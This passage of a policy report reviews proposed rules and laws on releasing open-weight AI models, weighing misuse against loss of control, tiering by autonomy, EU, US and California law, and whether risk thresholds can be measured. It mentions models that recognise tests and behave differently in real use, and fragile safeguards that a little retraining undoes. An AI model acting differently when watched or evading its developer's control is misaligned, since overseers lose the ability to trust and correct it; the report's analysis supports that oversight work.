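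Tse and colleagues recommend that developers weigh four things when deciding how cautious to be: where people will use the model, who or what could cause harm with it (including misalignment), what it can do after the most skilled users have modified it, and how well society could absorb the harm. They put no numbers on any of the four and recommend a "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

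### Safeguards before training and after release

Tse and colleagues want developers to do more before training starts, since developers can't supervise a model after publishing its weights. They recommend estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, because this difference grows as models get larger. They also recommend filtering dangerous information out of the training data, although a filtered model can still use such information if someone provides it while the model is running.

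Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model are fragile. Researchers have defeated some of the best ones by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer method confines a chosen ability to one part of the network during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the release. In principle, a developer could use it to release a model that is good at chemistry but poor at AI research. So far the method has worked only at small scale, and the ability to do AI research may depend on too many other skills for anyone to separate it.

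After a model is released, the job of overseeing it moves to the companies that distribute and host models, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. They can check who downloads a model, monitor use on their own servers and trace which published models were built from others. Developers can put hidden marks in the weights to help others recognise modified copies, though a determined person can remove the marks. Nobody has settled who is responsible when a modified model causes harm.

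These measures work better against misuse than against loss of control. An identity check may stop a criminal, but a well-meaning university with poor monitoring will pass it. Tracing a model's origin helps investigators after an attack but doesn't stop a running agent. The framework does address control directly in one recommendation, that developers disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, whether anyone monitors all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. An operator who read this disclosure would at least know what the developer had been able to see.

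### A ban on publishing the most capable systems

Toh and Jain propose that nobody publish the weights of systems in their highest tier. They sort systems by ability, autonomy, field of use, and a combination of declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each system gets the highest tier that any one of these criteria indicates, so a developer can't lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

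This scheme has no separate test for research ability. When rating ability, the evaluations that should count most are those covering biological, chemical and cyber risks, persuasion, and whether a system can copy and spread itself. But an automated researcher would probably reach the top tier through its autonomy, which Toh and Jain rate from 0 to 4. A system at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act outside its own environment, and one at level 4 can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Either level moves a system towards the top tier even if its other abilities don't.

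Autonomy is hard to rate before release because it depends on more than the weights. The same model might answer single questions in one product and run for days with a budget and a team of sub-agents in another. Toh and Jain acknowledge that people who download a model can build it into an agent. The rating would therefore have to cover the most autonomous agent anyone could plausibly build from the weights, including with tools that don't exist yet. If applied strictly, this rule might apply to many useful models that nobody would call dangerous.

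They want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers using criteria set by an international standards organisation. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest. But governments would have to give those bodies the power to refuse a release, and a ban in one country wouldn't stop a developer in another.

### Research priorities agreed in Singapore

More than 100 participants from 13 countries, including researchers, developers and officials, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. For open-weight models, they want better tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains a model to cause harm, better filtering of training data, more reliable ways to remove dangerous knowledge, and tools to trace harmful models. Since prevention will sometimes fail, they also want society to prepare for misuse.

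They treat loss of control and the automation of AI research as a separate subject. Their priorities there are tests that work even if a model knows it is being tested, clear red lines, ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and better information for governments about what companies use internally. Tse and Galeev, who worked on the November framework, also helped write these priorities. Both documents discuss open weights mainly in terms of misuse, and control mainly in terms of systems that stay with their developers. Neither focuses on how to keep control of a published model that can do AI research.

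### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid publishing weights. It exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless they have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Anyone who significantly changes a published model's abilities or risks by modifying it becomes its provider and takes on duties too.

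In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that sets out how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues point out that signing it is voluntary and that it steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model, including any open or closed release, only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria.

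American rules require less. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. According to Toh and Jain, a federal review in 2024 found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor them and act if necessary. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models, and noted that a senior White House adviser wanted the United States to lead in them.

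California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks. The law counts a model evading its developer's or user's control as a possible cause of catastrophe, so the developers it covers must address loss of control in their published plans, whether or not they release model weights. The law does not set a level of risk at which they must withhold the weights.

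### Whether anyone can measure the thresholds

A threshold can guide an irreversible decision only if somebody can tell in time that a model has crossed it. The existing and proposed rules differ a good deal in this respect:

| Rule | Can someone measure it before release? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level for self-improvement | Partly, through tests of coding and of replicating papers | OpenAI |
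| The red line for loss of control that Tse and colleagues adopt | Only by judgement | The developer, plus outside auditors for models that exceed the best closed ones |
| Toh and Jain's highest tier | Partly; autonomy depends on what others build | An independent body, if governments create one |
| The EU's presumption of systemic risk | Yes, even before training | The developer, under EU supervision |
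| Acceptable risk under the EU's Code | Only against criteria the developer has written | The developer, under EU supervision |

The EU's limit on training is the easiest to measure but the least informative about control. Toh and Jain call the amount of training a coarse guide to a model's ability that becomes less reliable as developers learn to train more efficiently. A later model could therefore do better research than today's models while staying under the limit.

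Tests of ability are more relevant, but they can only show the least a model can do, because someone may later get more out of it. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the interview study, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The risk of losing control is even harder to assess, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The participants in Singapore considered assessing this risk closer to prediction than to empirical science.

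Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues note, so they may behave differently in real use. A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistaken assessment when this happens, but one that has published the weights may never see the behaviour.
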